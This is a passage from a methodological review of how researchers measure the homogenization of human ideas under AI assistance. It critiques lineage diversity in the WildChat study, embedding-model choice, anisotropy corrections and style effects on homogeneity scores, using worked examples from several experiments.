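Topic entropy treats similar concepts, such as bus fares and bus routes, as entirely different when they fall on opposite sides of a cut. Lineage diversity is meant to fix this problem, but it also has a weakness.

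### How a few repeats can dominate lineage diversity

To calculate lineage diversity, the researcher draws two concepts at random from the conversations and finds the smallest cluster that contains both. The number of concepts in the whole tree, |T|, divided by the number in that cluster, |Tᵤᵥ|, is 1 for unrelated concepts, which have only the whole tree in common. For two copies of the same concept it is |T|. The score is

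lineage diversity = 1 − log(average of |T|/|Tᵤᵥ|) / log |T|

The score is 1 if all pairs are unrelated and 0 if all are identical. But the formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, so a few very large ratios can outweigh all the others. Suppose 0.1% of pairs in a tree of a million concepts are identical and the rest are unrelated. The average ratio is 0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.999 × 1, or about 1,001. Its logarithm is about half the logarithm of a million, so the score falls from 1 to about 0.5.

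One concept that makes up 3.2% of all mentions is enough to make 0.1% of pairs identical, because the chance of drawing it twice is 0.032 squared, or about 0.001.

| One concept's share of all mentions | Identical pairs | Lineage diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.67 |
| 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.33 |

The same repetition would barely change topic entropy. If the other 96.8% of mentions were spread evenly over 100 topics and the repeated concept belonged to one of them, the effective number of topics would be 97 instead of 100. Lineage diversity would also be much less sensitive if its formula took the logarithm of each ratio before averaging. With 0.1% identical pairs, it would then be 0.999.

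A score of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret. Qiu and colleagues say it indicates a "significantly homogeneous corpus", in which all the concepts fall within a small part of the tree. In a tree of a million concepts, that part would contain about a thousand. The same score can come from a collection in which 999 out of 1,000 pairs have nothing in common.

In WildChat, repetition could come from a prompt that many people copied, a class assignment, or one user running a script. The filter catches only templates with more than 76 copies and an identical opening. When Qiu and colleagues put the removed conversations back, support for both of their predictions got stronger, as expected if repeated prompts lower the score. A modest change in how often people reused a few prompts could therefore have caused the drops in the filtered data, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

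### Where the measures disagree

Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design to test how new model versions affected diversity. They fitted one curve to diversity before the website switched versions and another to diversity afterward, then tested whether the slope changed abruptly at the switch. Most other influences change gradually, so an abrupt change in slope is some evidence that the new version caused it. The inference fails if something else changed abruptly at the same time, such as who was using the site.

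The trend in lineage diversity of value-laden concepts turned downward at all three switches for which data exist. Over the whole year, this measure fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. The other measures gave fairly consistent results for GPT-4 but conflicting results for GPT-3.5-turbo. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the table shows the trend over the year, the bend at the model's last update (version 0125), and the results of a separate analysis of individual users. Results without a p-value are significant at the 5% level.

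| Measure | GPT-3.5-turbo over the year | GPT-3.5-turbo at the 0125 update | Individual users, per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, value-laden | Up | Down | Down (p = 0.07) |
| Lineage diversity, all conversations | Down | Down | Down (p = 0.50) |
| Lineage diversity, templates removed | Up | Not significant (p = 0.15) | Down (p = 0.35) |
| Depth diversity, value-laden | Down | Down (p = 0.41) | Down (p = 0.98) |
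| Topic entropy, value-laden | Not significant (p = 0.09) | Up (p = 0.06) | Down |
| Jaccard distance, value-laden | Up | Down (p = 0.63) | Down |

Lineage diversity for GPT-3.5-turbo trends down, but it trends up when the templated conversations are removed. Depth and lineage diversity also have opposite trends for the same value-laden concepts, even though both depend on where pairs of concepts meet in the same tree. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have changed how they divided their work between the two models, but say this wouldn't explain the large difference in value-laden concepts.

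The analysis of individual users covered the most active 1% and estimated how the diversity of a person's concepts changed with each version update, controlling for the date, language, conversation length and other factors. All six estimates are negative, but they would tend to agree even if the result were a fluke, because the six measures share the same concepts and tree and mostly cover the same people. Only two are significant, topic entropy (p = 0.035) and Jaccard distance (p = 0.030). Neither is significant after a standard correction for running six tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008.

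These regressions also compare concepts only within one person's conversations, so a negative estimate means that the person raised a narrower range of subjects, not that people converged. If every user narrowed to a different specialty, all six estimates would be negative even though the users had become less alike.

Qiu and colleagues call their results "early-stage evidence", acknowledge that they couldn't rule out every confounder, write that they aren't yet certain why the drops occur, and recommend randomized experiments. In the abstract of a workshop version, they write that they began the project after seeing a loss of diversity in ChatGPT usage data. If those were the WildChat data, they partly tested their hypothesis on the observations that suggested it. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a later paper on measuring the diversity of knowledge in language models, cites the study,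 but there doesn't seem to be a published re-analysis of the WildChat result. A useful one would average the logarithms, try cuts other than 1%, and count each user's repeated prompts only once.

The WildChat study is weak evidence that people's ideas are converging. Its main measure shows downward bends, but that measure is unusually sensitive to repetition, and less sensitive measures don't consistently show the same bends.

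### Pools of human and machine ideas

Experiments avoid many of these problems because everyone does the same task, but the choice of measure still matters a great deal. Deng and colleagues had 99 people propose ten fitness products each, and ran 99 separate sessions of the language model GPT-4o with the same instructions. They gave every idea one label for its health goal, one for the psychological need it meets and one for its product form. For example, a portable dumbbell set for travelers was labeled strength, convenience and traditional equipment.

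The researchers had to decide how specific these labels should be. A language model first produced 192 distinct labels, then reduced them to 21 categories. The researchers revised these to 28. They separated balance from flexibility because different products serve the two, and merged guidance with progress tracking because many products fitted both. They had two language models apply the final categories, and the models agreed on 77% of labels. Among the human ideas, one model's labels formed 208 different combinations and the other's formed 224.

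The gap between people and GPT-4o grows with the number of ideas in the pool. With all 990 ideas from each side, people produced 208 combinations and GPT-4o produced 89, a ratio of 2.3. In random pools of 100 ideas, the averages were 59.2 and 39.5, a ratio of 1.5. Even a narrow source of ideas doesn't repeat itself much in a small pool, but as the pool grows, a narrow source runs out of new combinations sooner than a broad one.

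Deng and colleagues also tried two measures based on embeddings. The first links any two ideas with a cosine similarity above 0.80, treats each connected group as one concept, and divides the number of concepts by the number of ideas. The result was 98.8% for people and 47.8% for GPT-4o in the full pools, but 99.3% and 86.4% in pools of 100. In a larger pool, two ideas that aren't very similar are more likely to be linked through a chain of others and counted as one concept. The second measure is 100 minus the similarity score that Doshi and Hauser used for stories. It hardly depends on pool size. People scored 11.6 and GPT-4o scored 6.9 in the full pools, compared with 11.5 and 7.0 in the small ones.

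All five measures in the next table use the same pools of 100 ideas. The last column shows the gap divided by the typical variation between random pools.

| Measure | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's shortfall | Standardized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories used, of 28 | 26.3 | 18.8 | 29% | 6.8 |
| Combinations of labels | 59.2 | 39.5 | 33% | 5.0 |
| Labels that differ in an average pair, of 3 | 2.40 | 2.05 | 15% | 6.6 |
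| Distinct concepts (embeddings) | 99.3% | 86.4% | 13% | 4.6 |
| Distance from the other ideas (embeddings) | 11.5 | 7.0 | 39% | 16.4 |

Deng and colleagues argue in their main text that embeddings exaggerate the gap. In the table, this holds for only one of the two embedding measures, as they acknowledge in an appendix. The other has the smallest standardized gap of all. The first measure's standardized gap of 16.4 is so high partly because its score varies very little from one random pool to the next. GPT-4o's shortfall on that measure is 39%, not far above the 33% for combinations.

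The choice of measure can change whether people's ideas or a model's appear more diverse. When Deng and colleagues gave each GPT-4o session the persona of a different ordinary person and had it revise a list of short ideas to make them more distinct, it produced 264 combinations, compared with 208 for people. Its share of distinct concepts was also slightly higher, at 100% against 98.8%. But its ideas were closer to one another on the second embedding measure, with a score of 10.1 against 11.6. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model outperformed humans, which is true of the categories they chose, but someone using only the second embedding measure would have concluded the opposite.

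## Choosing an embedding model and correcting its geometry

The homogeneity score, the Vendi score and most methods of finding topics start from embeddings, so their results depend on which texts the embedding model places close together. Models differ in this because developers train them on different tasks. Many models also crowd all their embeddings together, and a common correction for this can make similarity appear to fall when it has actually risen.

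### What training rewards

Developers train masked-word models such as DeBERTa by hiding or replacing some of the words in ordinary text and having the model recover the originals or spot the replacements. The model produces a list of numbers for each word or word fragment, and researchers average these lists to get one embedding for the whole text. The training never compares two whole texts, so it doesn't reward the model for placing texts with the same meaning close together.

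Developers of sentence-pair models, such as all-mpnet-base-v2 (mpnet for short), usually start with a masked-word model and train it further on pairs of matching texts. A common method takes a batch of pairs and, for each text a and its partner b, tries to reduce

loss = −log( e^(cos(a, b)/τ) / Σ e^(cos(a, b′)/τ) )

where the sum runs over every partner b′ in the batch and τ is a small constant. Suppose a batch has four pairs, τ is 0.1, and a has a cosine of 0.8 with its own partner. If its cosine with each of the other three partners is 0.3, the loss is 0.02. If those cosines are 0.7, the loss is 0.74. Placing all texts close together is therefore costly, and sentence-pair models tend to spread their embeddings out more than masked-word models do. But the other texts in a batch are mostly about other subjects, so recognizing the subject is usually enough to find the right partner.

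Retrieval models, such as BGE and Qwen3-Embedding, learn in a similar way from search queries and the passages that answer them. A passage for closing Mill Street and a passage against it both answer the query "Should Mill Street close?", so training can pull both toward the query and therefore toward each other. Many current models mix these tasks. Some also accept an instruction about what to look for, but the instruction has limited effect. When Sparacino and colleagues deleted words such as "supporting" or "attacking" from the instructions, the similarity scores of untuned models hardly changed.

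### Anisotropy

A model's embeddings are anisotropic when they crowd into a narrow range of directions, so that even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu embedded the same Reddit comments with three models and compared random pairs. They also computed the first principal direction, the direction that accounts for the most squared length across all the embeddings.

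| | DeBERTa | BGE | mpnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine of random pairs | 0.924 | 0.520 | 0.111 |
| First direction's share of total squared length | 92.5% | 52.5% | 12.6% |
| First direction's share of the homogeneity score | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.4% |

The alarming values in the last row are mostly a consequence of the formula for all three models. In a large group, the score is nearly the squared length of the average embedding, and the first principal direction here is nearly the direction of that average. This is why the first two rows are so similar. Almost all of the score will lie along this direction in any model whose average embedding is long enough. The cosine of random pairs separates good models from bad ones more clearly than the last row does.

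A high baseline leaves little room for the score to rise. A 0.01 rise in a group's homogeneity score covers 13% of the remaining distance to 1 under DeBERTa, 2% under BGE and 1% under mpnet, so raw changes are not comparable across models. One remedy is to subtract the random-pair baseline μ from a cosine and divide by 1 − μ, so that 0 means "as similar as unrelated texts" and 1 still means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. A cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.34 under DeBERTa and 0.94 under mpnet. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a correction of this kind because unrelated questions had cosines above 0.90 inside several Qwen language models.

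Commercial embedding models vary widely too. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, embedded 1,202 sentences in Bangla, English and Hindi with five of them. The baseline, or mean cosine, was 0.15 for two OpenAI models, 0.32 for Qwen3, 0.57 for Gemini and 0.70 for Mistral. Models with lower baselines weren't reliably better on an emotion-recognition test (r = −0.48, p = 0.41, with only five models), although Sadab and Sakhawat had at first taken the gaps for differences in quality. A high baseline is a reason to look more closely at a model, but it doesn't prove that the model captures meaning badly.

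### Centering, removing directions and whitening

Researchers have three common ways to reduce anisotropy.

- Centering subtracts the average embedding from every embedding. Researchers usually then rescale each result to length 1, which is called renormalizing.
- Removing leading directions deletes the part of each embedding that lies along the first principal direction, or the first few.
- Whitening centers the embeddings and then divides the coordinate along each principal direction by its standard deviation, so that every direction has the same variance.

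All three need to use all of the study's texts together. If a researcher centers each group on its own average, every group's average becomes zero and every homogeneity score drops to about zero, which erases the difference the researcher was looking for.

When Sadab and Sakhawat centered their sentence embeddings, the mean cosine for all five models fell to between −0.0008 and 0.0013. Centering nearly guarantees this result, because centered embeddings sum to zero and the dot products between them therefore average slightly below zero, regardless of the texts' content. The mean cosine of an entire centered collection thus provides almost no information, and only differences between groups within the collection are worth interpreting.

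Centering also leaves some crowding. After Liu and Shu centered the DeBERTa embeddings, the leading direction still accounted for 56% of the homogeneity score and the next four for another 29%. Removing directions is risky because a leading direction can carry real content. If the town's main disagreement is over the fee on cars, the leading direction in its answers may separate supporters from opponents. On Reddit, removing the leading DeBERTa direction left an estimate whose sign depended on the year the analysis started.

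Whitening gives more weight to directions with little variance, which can be useful. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examined 21 language models and found that information about which language a text was in had moved to directions that some similarity measures ignore or play down. But whitening also amplifies noise, and if a collection has no more texts than the embeddings have numbers, full whitening typically gives every pair of texts exactly the same similarity. Doshi and Hauser's 293 stories would all have a cosine of −1/292 with one another under any of the three models above, which produce 768 numbers per text. A researcher who wants to whiten a small collection has to estimate the scaling from a much larger one or keep only a few directions.

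### How centering reversed a real effect

Doshi and Hauser ran a randomized experiment, so there is good reason to believe the rise in similarity they found was real. They gave each writer one of three subjects (an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet) and asked for a story of exactly eight sentences, suitable for readers aged about 15 to 24. They assigned 95 writers to work alone, 100 to have the option of one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and 98 to have the option of up to five. The writers could read the ideas but couldn't copy and paste them. In the one-idea group, 82 writers asked for an idea, and in the five-idea group, 93 asked for at least one. The analysis kept all writers in their assigned groups, whether or not they had asked for an idea.

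The published score, each story's similarity to the average of the other stories in its group, was higher in both AI groups. For writers offered one idea, it rose by 0.56 standard deviations of the unaided stories' scores. Liu and Shu embedded the stories again with DeBERTa, BGE and mpnet, and the effect held under all three without centering, at 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations for the published kind of score and 0.58 to 1.03 for the homogeneity score. Even DeBERTa led to the right conclusion. Random assignment had made the groups of writers alike in other respects, which protects a study from some of the faults of a poor model.

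Then Liu and Shu centered the embeddings on the average of all the stories and renormalized them. The effect became −0.39 standard deviations under BGE, −0.30 under DeBERTa and −0.23 under mpnet. Someone who followed the standard advice to center would have reported that AI ideas made the stories more varied.

Renormalizing keeps each text's direction from the overall average but discards its distance. Suppose two people stand ten meters north and ten meters south of a fountain. They are twenty meters apart, but their cosine is −1 because they lie in opposite directions from the fountain. Two other people stand a kilometer from the fountain, one to the east and one to the northeast. They are 765 meters apart, and their cosine is 0.71. By cosine, the second pair is more similar, even though they stand much farther apart.

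After centering, the embeddings of the AI-assisted stories were 0.31 to 0.61 standard deviations shorter than those of the unaided stories, meaning they were closer to the overall average. This was partly because two-thirds of the stories came from the AI groups, which pulled the average toward them.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this reverses the result. Unaided stories have a homogeneity score of 0.50, and AI-assisted stories have 0.55. The averages of the two groups are 0.3 apart. Two-thirds of the stories are AI-assisted, so the overall average is 0.1 from the AI-assisted average and 0.2 from the unaided average.

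| | Unaided | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity score, raw | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Mean squared distance to the group's centroid | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Squared distance from the group's centroid to the overall average | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Mean squared length after centering | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Homogeneity score after centering and renormalizing (approximate) | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Each figure in the last row is the figure in the third row divided by the one in the fourth. The unaided stories now get the higher score, mainly because their group is smaller, which puts its average farther from the overall average. If the researcher gave the two groups equal weight in the overall average, the scores would be 0.043 and 0.048. The difference between them would have the correct sign again but would be about a tenth of its original size.

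Squared distance to the group's centroid avoids the problem because centering doesn't change it, as long as you don't renormalize afterward. Subtracting the overall average c from both a story x and a group centroid m leaves their difference the same: (x − c) − (m − c) = x − m. Liu and Shu measured each story's squared distance to the centroid of the other stories in its group and recovered an effect of 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations.

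That isn't independent confirmation, though, because for embeddings of length 1 the average of these squared distances contains the same information as the raw homogeneity score, H. Researchers who compare groups can usually leave the embeddings uncentered and report H next to the random-pair baseline. Anisotropy changes the scale of H, but subtracting the shared offset doesn't change the distances between texts, so it doesn't stop them from reflecting the wrong things, such as text length.

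### Opposing positions

The four embedding models struggled to tell agreement from disagreement when Blair and colleagues rewrote people's opinions, and they were also weak on real opinions. Given a person's text and two statements that the person had rated differently, the models placed the preferred statement closer to the text in 58% to 65% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

Embedding models can place opposite claims close together. *ArguAgent* (2026), which presents a system that groups science students for discussion, tried to sort responses by position by clustering them with an OpenAI embedding model. The model couldn't separate "Objects DO change shape" from "Objects DON'T change shape", so the paper used a language model to extract the claims instead. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares each sentence with a negated version and a slightly garbled one, and some models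 place the negated version closer to the original than the garbled one. Negation also becomes harder to detect as sentences get longer, presumably because one word makes up a smaller part of the text.

Embeddings do contain some information about positions, but cosine similarity gives it little weight. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of left- and right-leaning questions about the same news story, with the same framing. In one pair, the left-leaning question asks whether a higher minimum wage is a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning one asks whether it unfairly distributes job losses. All five embedding models retrieved articles that leaned slightly toward the questioner's side. A simple classifier could also identify the side from the embeddings of four of the models, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy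 with a maximum of 1) of about 0.85.

A researcher with labeled examples can make embeddings more sensitive to stance. Blair and colleagues used people's votes to find the embedding directions that predict agreement on a particular topic, and discarded the rest. In their example about whether something should be legal, the similarity between opposing statements fell from 0.87 to −0.74, while the similarity between agreeing statements rose from 0.82 to 0.99. Training the whole model further has less predictable effects. Sparacino and colleagues did this and got fewer results on the wrong side of an argument, but on one test set the share of results with the right stance and the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

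An embedding model that doesn't separate opposing positions well can make people's ideas appear to converge. If residents stop writing about six different subjects and start arguing about whether to close Mill Street, the embeddings of their texts will move closer together even as the town becomes more divided. Such a model can also hide a difference between populations. A forum where everyone wants the street closed may have nearly the same homogeneity score as one that is evenly split.

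### Languages, dialects and specialist fields

A model trained on little text in a language may separate ideas in that language poorly. The best available evidence comes from general language models. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) ran sentences in 30 languages through nine such models and measured the cosine similarity between random pairs of word fragments. Languages with less text available online generally had higher cosines, especially in the models' later layers. In the final layer, the rank correlation between the amount of text and the cosine was negative for every model, from −0.25 for one Gemma model to −0.95 for one Llama model. Amharic was an exception to the pattern, which Meyer and Buys attribute to its script.

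These cosines are between word fragments in models that were not trained to compare texts, so the problem could be much larger or smaller in an embedding model. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) reports a related result for word fragments, whose embeddings are more crowded together in multilingual models than in comparable monolingual ones. If embedding models share these tendencies, Wolof speakers' ideas could look more alike in a survey than those of French speakers who gave an equally wide range of answers.

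In collections that mix languages, embeddings may reflect the language of a text as well as its ideas. Sadab and Sakhawat found that a simple classifier could tell Bangla, English and Hindi sentences apart with more than 99.3% accuracy from the embeddings of four of the five commercial models. The sentences weren't translations of one another, so differences in subject could explain some of this accuracy. But if language itself separates the embeddings, a bilingual forum that switches to English will appear to converge even if its members' ideas stay the same.

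Dialect can have a similar effect. Tang and colleagues took 4,999 health questions in mainstream American English and used software to rewrite each one three times with features of African American Language. They checked where five embedding models ranked the doctor's original reply among 112,165 replies. All five ranked it lower for the rewritten questions, and a simple classifier could identify the dialect from the embeddings with an F1 score of about 0.99. Tang and colleagues say the software added some noise, which probably exaggerates the effect. The natural questions they collected showed a gap in the same direction, but came from different patients with different complaints.

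*The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for one small embedding model, in which sentences were closer to their dialect versions than to translations or deliberately altered versions. The two findings are compatible because a small shift can still matter if many texts share it. Averaging many embeddings mostly cancels out random quirks of wording, but not a shared shift.

If a share p of a group's text embeddings are shifted by the same vector d, the mean squared distance to the centroid rises by about p(1 − p)|d|². For example, if a text and its dialect version have a cosine of 0.95, and the difference is the same for every text, then |d|² is 0.1. If half the writers in a group use the dialect, this adds about 0.025 to the group's dispersion. If those writers all switched to the mainstream variety, the homogeneity score would rise by about the same amount without any change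 in their ideas. Some published effects of AI assistance are about that size.

Specialist fields could pose the same problem as languages with little text. A general model may have been trained on few papers about a topic such as kidney dialysis, and might place two competing treatments close together because both texts use the same rare vocabulary. There seems to be little direct evidence on how much this affects diversity scores. A researcher can test a model for this problem by asking a specialist for twenty pairs of texts that make the same proposal and twenty pairs that make different ones, then checking whether the model scores the first set as more similar.

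### AI-written text

Several studies have found that retrieval models rank AI-written passages above human-written passages with much the same meaning. Training seems to cause this. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) compared human and AI versions of the same documents. Models not trained on labeled search results did not consistently favor either version. Further training on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of web searches with labeled answers, consistently shifted rankings toward the AI versions, and training on AI-written documents produced a strong preference for them.

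*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) offers an explanation for why some search models prefer AI-written text. In search training data, passages labeled as good answers differ from the others in fluency and in how specific their vocabulary is, and AI-written text differs from human text in similar ways. A model can therefore learn to treat these features as signs of a good answer. The preference was strongest in models trained on search labels and less consistent in general-purpose embedding models.

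These experiments measured how close a passage is to a query, whereas diversity studies measure how close people's texts are to each other. But if AI assistance gives many texts the same features, and the model responds to those features, the embeddings of those texts will share a shift, as with dialect. With |d|² again at 0.1, dispersion would be 0.016 higher when 20% or 80% of writers use an assistant than when nobody does, 0.025 higher at 50%, and no higher at 100%. Even if everyone's ideas stayed the same, a study would find growing diversity as use rose from 0% to 50%, and convergence as it rose from 50% to 100%.

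### Seven embedding models on the same texts

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two experiments that show how much the choice of embedding model matters. In one, 200 people wrote short stories of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half the participants had to try an AI assistant at least once and could use it freely, while the other half wrote alone. Jo and Raghavan told half of each group that bonuses would reward originality and the other half that they would reward technical quality.

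The measures, chosen in advance, include seven embedding models and several measures of shared wording. Four of the models are for general use. Two, Style-Embedding and STAR, are meant to capture style. The last, ByT5, reads text as individual bytes. Among the measures of shared wording, BLEU counts shared word sequences, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The table gives the average similarity of AI-assisted texts minus that of unaided texts, so a positive number means the AI-assisted texts were more alike. A dagger marks p < 0.05 in a one-sided test.

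| Measure | Stories, originality | Stories, quality | Pitches, originality | Pitches, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.043† | 0.062† | 0.030 | 0.117† |
| mpnet | 0.043 | 0.076† | 0.020 | 0.098† |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | −0.005 | 0.027† | 0.034† | 0.106† |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.031† | 0.044† | 0.020 | 0.060† |
| Style-Embedding | −0.033 | 0.164† | 0.186† | 0.202† |
| STAR | 0.059† | 0.067† | 0.052† | 0.072† |
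| ByT5 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.020† | 0.001 |
| BLEU | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.033† | 0.052† |
| ROUGE-L | −0.003 | 0.002 | 0.034† | 0.064† |

When bonuses rewarded quality, AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike under every embedding model except ByT5. When bonuses rewarded originality, the result depended on the model. For stories, a researcher would have reported homogenization with MiniLM alone but not with Qwen3 alone. Across both experiments, 19 of the 28 comparisons with embedding models were significant.

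Measures of wording gave different results from the embeddings for stories but not for pitches. Jo and Raghavan suggest that people who edited AI-drafted stories varied the phrasing more successfully than the underlying narrative and style. The pitches left less room to vary the words because they were shorter and everyone worked from the same camera specifications. Two other wording measures pointed toward more variety in the AI-assisted stories, but the one-sided tests could only detect less variety. Results from the seven embedding models can't show whether the remaining similarity is in the ideas, especially since it appeared in all four columns with STAR, one of the style models.

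The raw differences are on different scales, so 0.202 under Style-Embedding isn't necessarily a larger effect than 0.117 under MiniLM. Jo and Raghavan therefore also calculated how much of the similarity in the assistant's first drafts survived into the final texts:

share retained = (final texts − unaided texts) / (first drafts − unaided texts)

where each term is a group's average similarity. For pitches, the four general-purpose models put this share at 49% to 68% when bonuses rewarded quality and 15% to 19% when they rewarded originality. The margins of error are wide, at roughly 17 to 27 percentage points either side, but the models agree much better on this scale than on the raw one. Six of the seven models also found that AI-assisted pitches were significantly more diverse under the originality bonus. For stories, none of the corresponding differences was significant at the 5% level.

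Jo and Raghavan's method of calculating uncertainty is worth copying. A group of 50 stories has 1,225 pairs, but each story appears in 49 of them, so the pairs aren't independent, and an ordinary t-test would make the results look too certain. They recalculated the average similarity with each participant left out in turn, and estimated the uncertainty from how much the average changed.

### Choosing and reporting several models

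The safest default is a model trained to compare whole texts. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies of homogenization and judged that four of the five using masked-word or general language models were at medium or higher risk of a length artifact. They found no study at that level of risk among the 14 that compared groups at one point in time with sentence-pair or commercial embedding models. These ratings are judgments of each study's method, and Liu and Shu didn't re-analyze most of the data.

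A small test on the study's own kind of text is more useful for choosing a model than rankings on public benchmarks. The researcher can write a few dozen trios like those of Blair and colleagues, each with an original text, a text that expresses the same idea in different words, and a text that expresses a different idea in similar words. The model should place the original closer to the text with the same idea than to the one with similar words. If the study compares languages, dialects, or people with and without AI, each group needs its own trios, because a model that separates ideas well for one group and poorly for another will bias the comparison even if its average performance is good.

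Before looking at the results, it is best to choose two or three models with different training, so that they are less likely to share the same faults, and to add at least one measure of wording. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), for example, tests whether language models repeat themselves more than people do, using 448,500 machine-written texts in 13 languages. Its main result comes from an OpenAI embedding model. It repeats the test with two other embedding models, including one unrelated to any of the language models under study, and with a measure that only counts shared four-character sequences. All four measures gave the same answer in every language. The character measure agreed with the main one on the direction of the difference in 97.7% of the 299 combinations of model and language, but it ranked the sizes of the differences somewhat differently (a correlation of 0.71).

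For each model, a report should give the exact name and version, the mean cosine of random pairs, and the difference between groups, both raw and in standard deviations. It should also state whether the researchers centered the embeddings, which texts they used to calculate the average, and whether they renormalized. If the centered and uncentered results have opposite signs, the report should include both, along with each group's average distance from the overall average, because that distance caused the reversal in the story experiment.

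When embedding models disagree, averaging their results or counting votes hides useful information. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) put 25 measures of similarity between different language models' answers on a common scale. Embedding similarity was the highest at 0.905, compared with 0.505 for ROUGE-L and 0.341 for BLEU. The average of those three is 0.58, which describes neither the wording nor the meaning. It would be more useful to read the pairs of texts on which the measures disagree most and see what those pairs have in common.

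## How writing style changes an embedding score

An embedding reflects a text's style as well as its content, so the homogeneity score can rise when people start to write alike, even if their ideas stay just as varied. How much it rises depends on how much the style changed and how strongly style affects the model's embeddings. In controlled tests, topic usually affects embeddings more than style does, but the results vary a lot between models.

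### A style-share model

Suppose that a share w of each embedding's squared length encodes style and the rest encodes ideas, and that style and ideas lie along perpendicular directions. An embedding of length 1 is then

x = √(1 − w) a + √w b

where a is an idea vector and b is a style vector, both of length 1. The dot product of two embeddings has no terms that mix ideas with style, because those directions are perpendicular. Averaging over all pairs of texts gives

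H = (1 − w) × idea similarity + w × style similarity

where idea similarity is the mean cosine between the texts' idea vectors, and style similarity is the mean cosine between their style vectors.

The table shows what could happen with w = 0.2 if everyone in the town ran their answers about traffic through the same editing tool.

| | Idea similarity | Style similarity | Homogeneity score |
|---|---|---|---|
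| Before the tool | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| With the tool, same ideas | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| No tool, but more similar ideas | 0.425 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| With the tool, but more varied ideas | 0.175 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The tool raises the score from 0.26 to 0.36 without changing anyone's ideas. A researcher who sees only the score can't distinguish this increase from real convergence, in which idea similarity rises from 0.30 to 0.425. The last row shows the opposite mistake, where the residents' ideas have become much more varied but their shared style hides the change.

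Readers can also use the model as a rough check on a published result. If ideas didn't change, style similarity must have risen by the change in the score divided by w. In Jo and Raghavan's experiment, AI-assisted stories scored 0.043 higher than unaided ones under mpnet when bonuses rewarded originality. If w = 0.2, a rise of about 0.22 in style similarity would be enough to produce this difference, but if w = 0.05, the rise would have to be 0.86, which is hard to believe.

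### What the model leaves out

The most doubtful assumption is that style and ideas are independent. When an assistant drafts a paragraph in favor of a congestion charge, it supplies both the proposal and the wording, so the two change together. The formula also needs extra terms if the idea and style directions overlap. With w = 0.2, an average cosine of 0.05 between one text's idea vector and another's style vector adds 0.04 to the score before any rescaling.

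*Content vs. Form* (2026) compares how well essay scores are explained by measures of style and by embeddings, which it treats as measures of content. The style measures also accounted for about 98% of the variation in scores that the embeddings explained. Perhaps people with good ideas also write well, or perhaps the embeddings contain a lot of style. In either case, subtracting everything related to style from the embeddings would probably remove much of the content too.

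The model also gives every text the same style share, w, although a text in heavy slang might have a larger share than a plain one. It counts everything except style as "ideas", including the subject, so idea similarity rises when texts move to a shared subject.

Finally, there is no simple way to find w for a real embedding model. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes an attempt to split embeddings into a content part and a style part. The training rewarded similar content parts for texts with the same content and similar style parts for texts with the same style. The split didn't work very well, because the "style" part mostly captured a sentence's grammatical structure. In one example, a sentence about West Australians boasting of their abundant lettuce became "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians".

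### Which features of style affect embeddings

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 models on 96 datasets related to style. In one type of task, a model must choose a text with the same style over one that shares only the topic. The general-purpose model mpnet succeeded 15% of the time, Qwen3-Embedding-8B 23%, and StyleDistance, the best style model, 44%. So when topic and style conflict, general-purpose embeddings mostly reflect the topic.

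Those embeddings still contain information about style. Rivera Soto and colleagues divided each of several linguistic features into five levels and trained simple classifiers to predict a text's level from its embedding. Accuracy was 46% with mpnet and 58% with RoBERTa, a masked-word model, compared with about 20% for guessing. Every masked-word model they tested also had a higher overall style score than every general-purpose embedding model, which is another reason to avoid masked-word models when measuring ideas.

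Embedding similarity is more closely related to similarity in grammar than to similarity in formatting. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compares 500 pairs of answers that language models gave to the same prompts. Cosine similarity under Qwen3-Embedding-8B correlated at 0.53 to 0.54 with similarity in grammar, such as the mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives, but at only 0.14 with similarity in the use of lists and about zero for headings. Two other embedding models gave similar results.

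Raters judged 90 of the pairs separately for meaning and for form, and their ratings of form depended heavily on lists and layout. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and 0.14 with the ratings of form, which wasn't statistically significant. So if an AI assistant gave everyone's essays the same headings and bullet points, readers would notice at once, but the homogeneity score might barely change. If it gave them all long, noun-heavy sentences, the score could change more.

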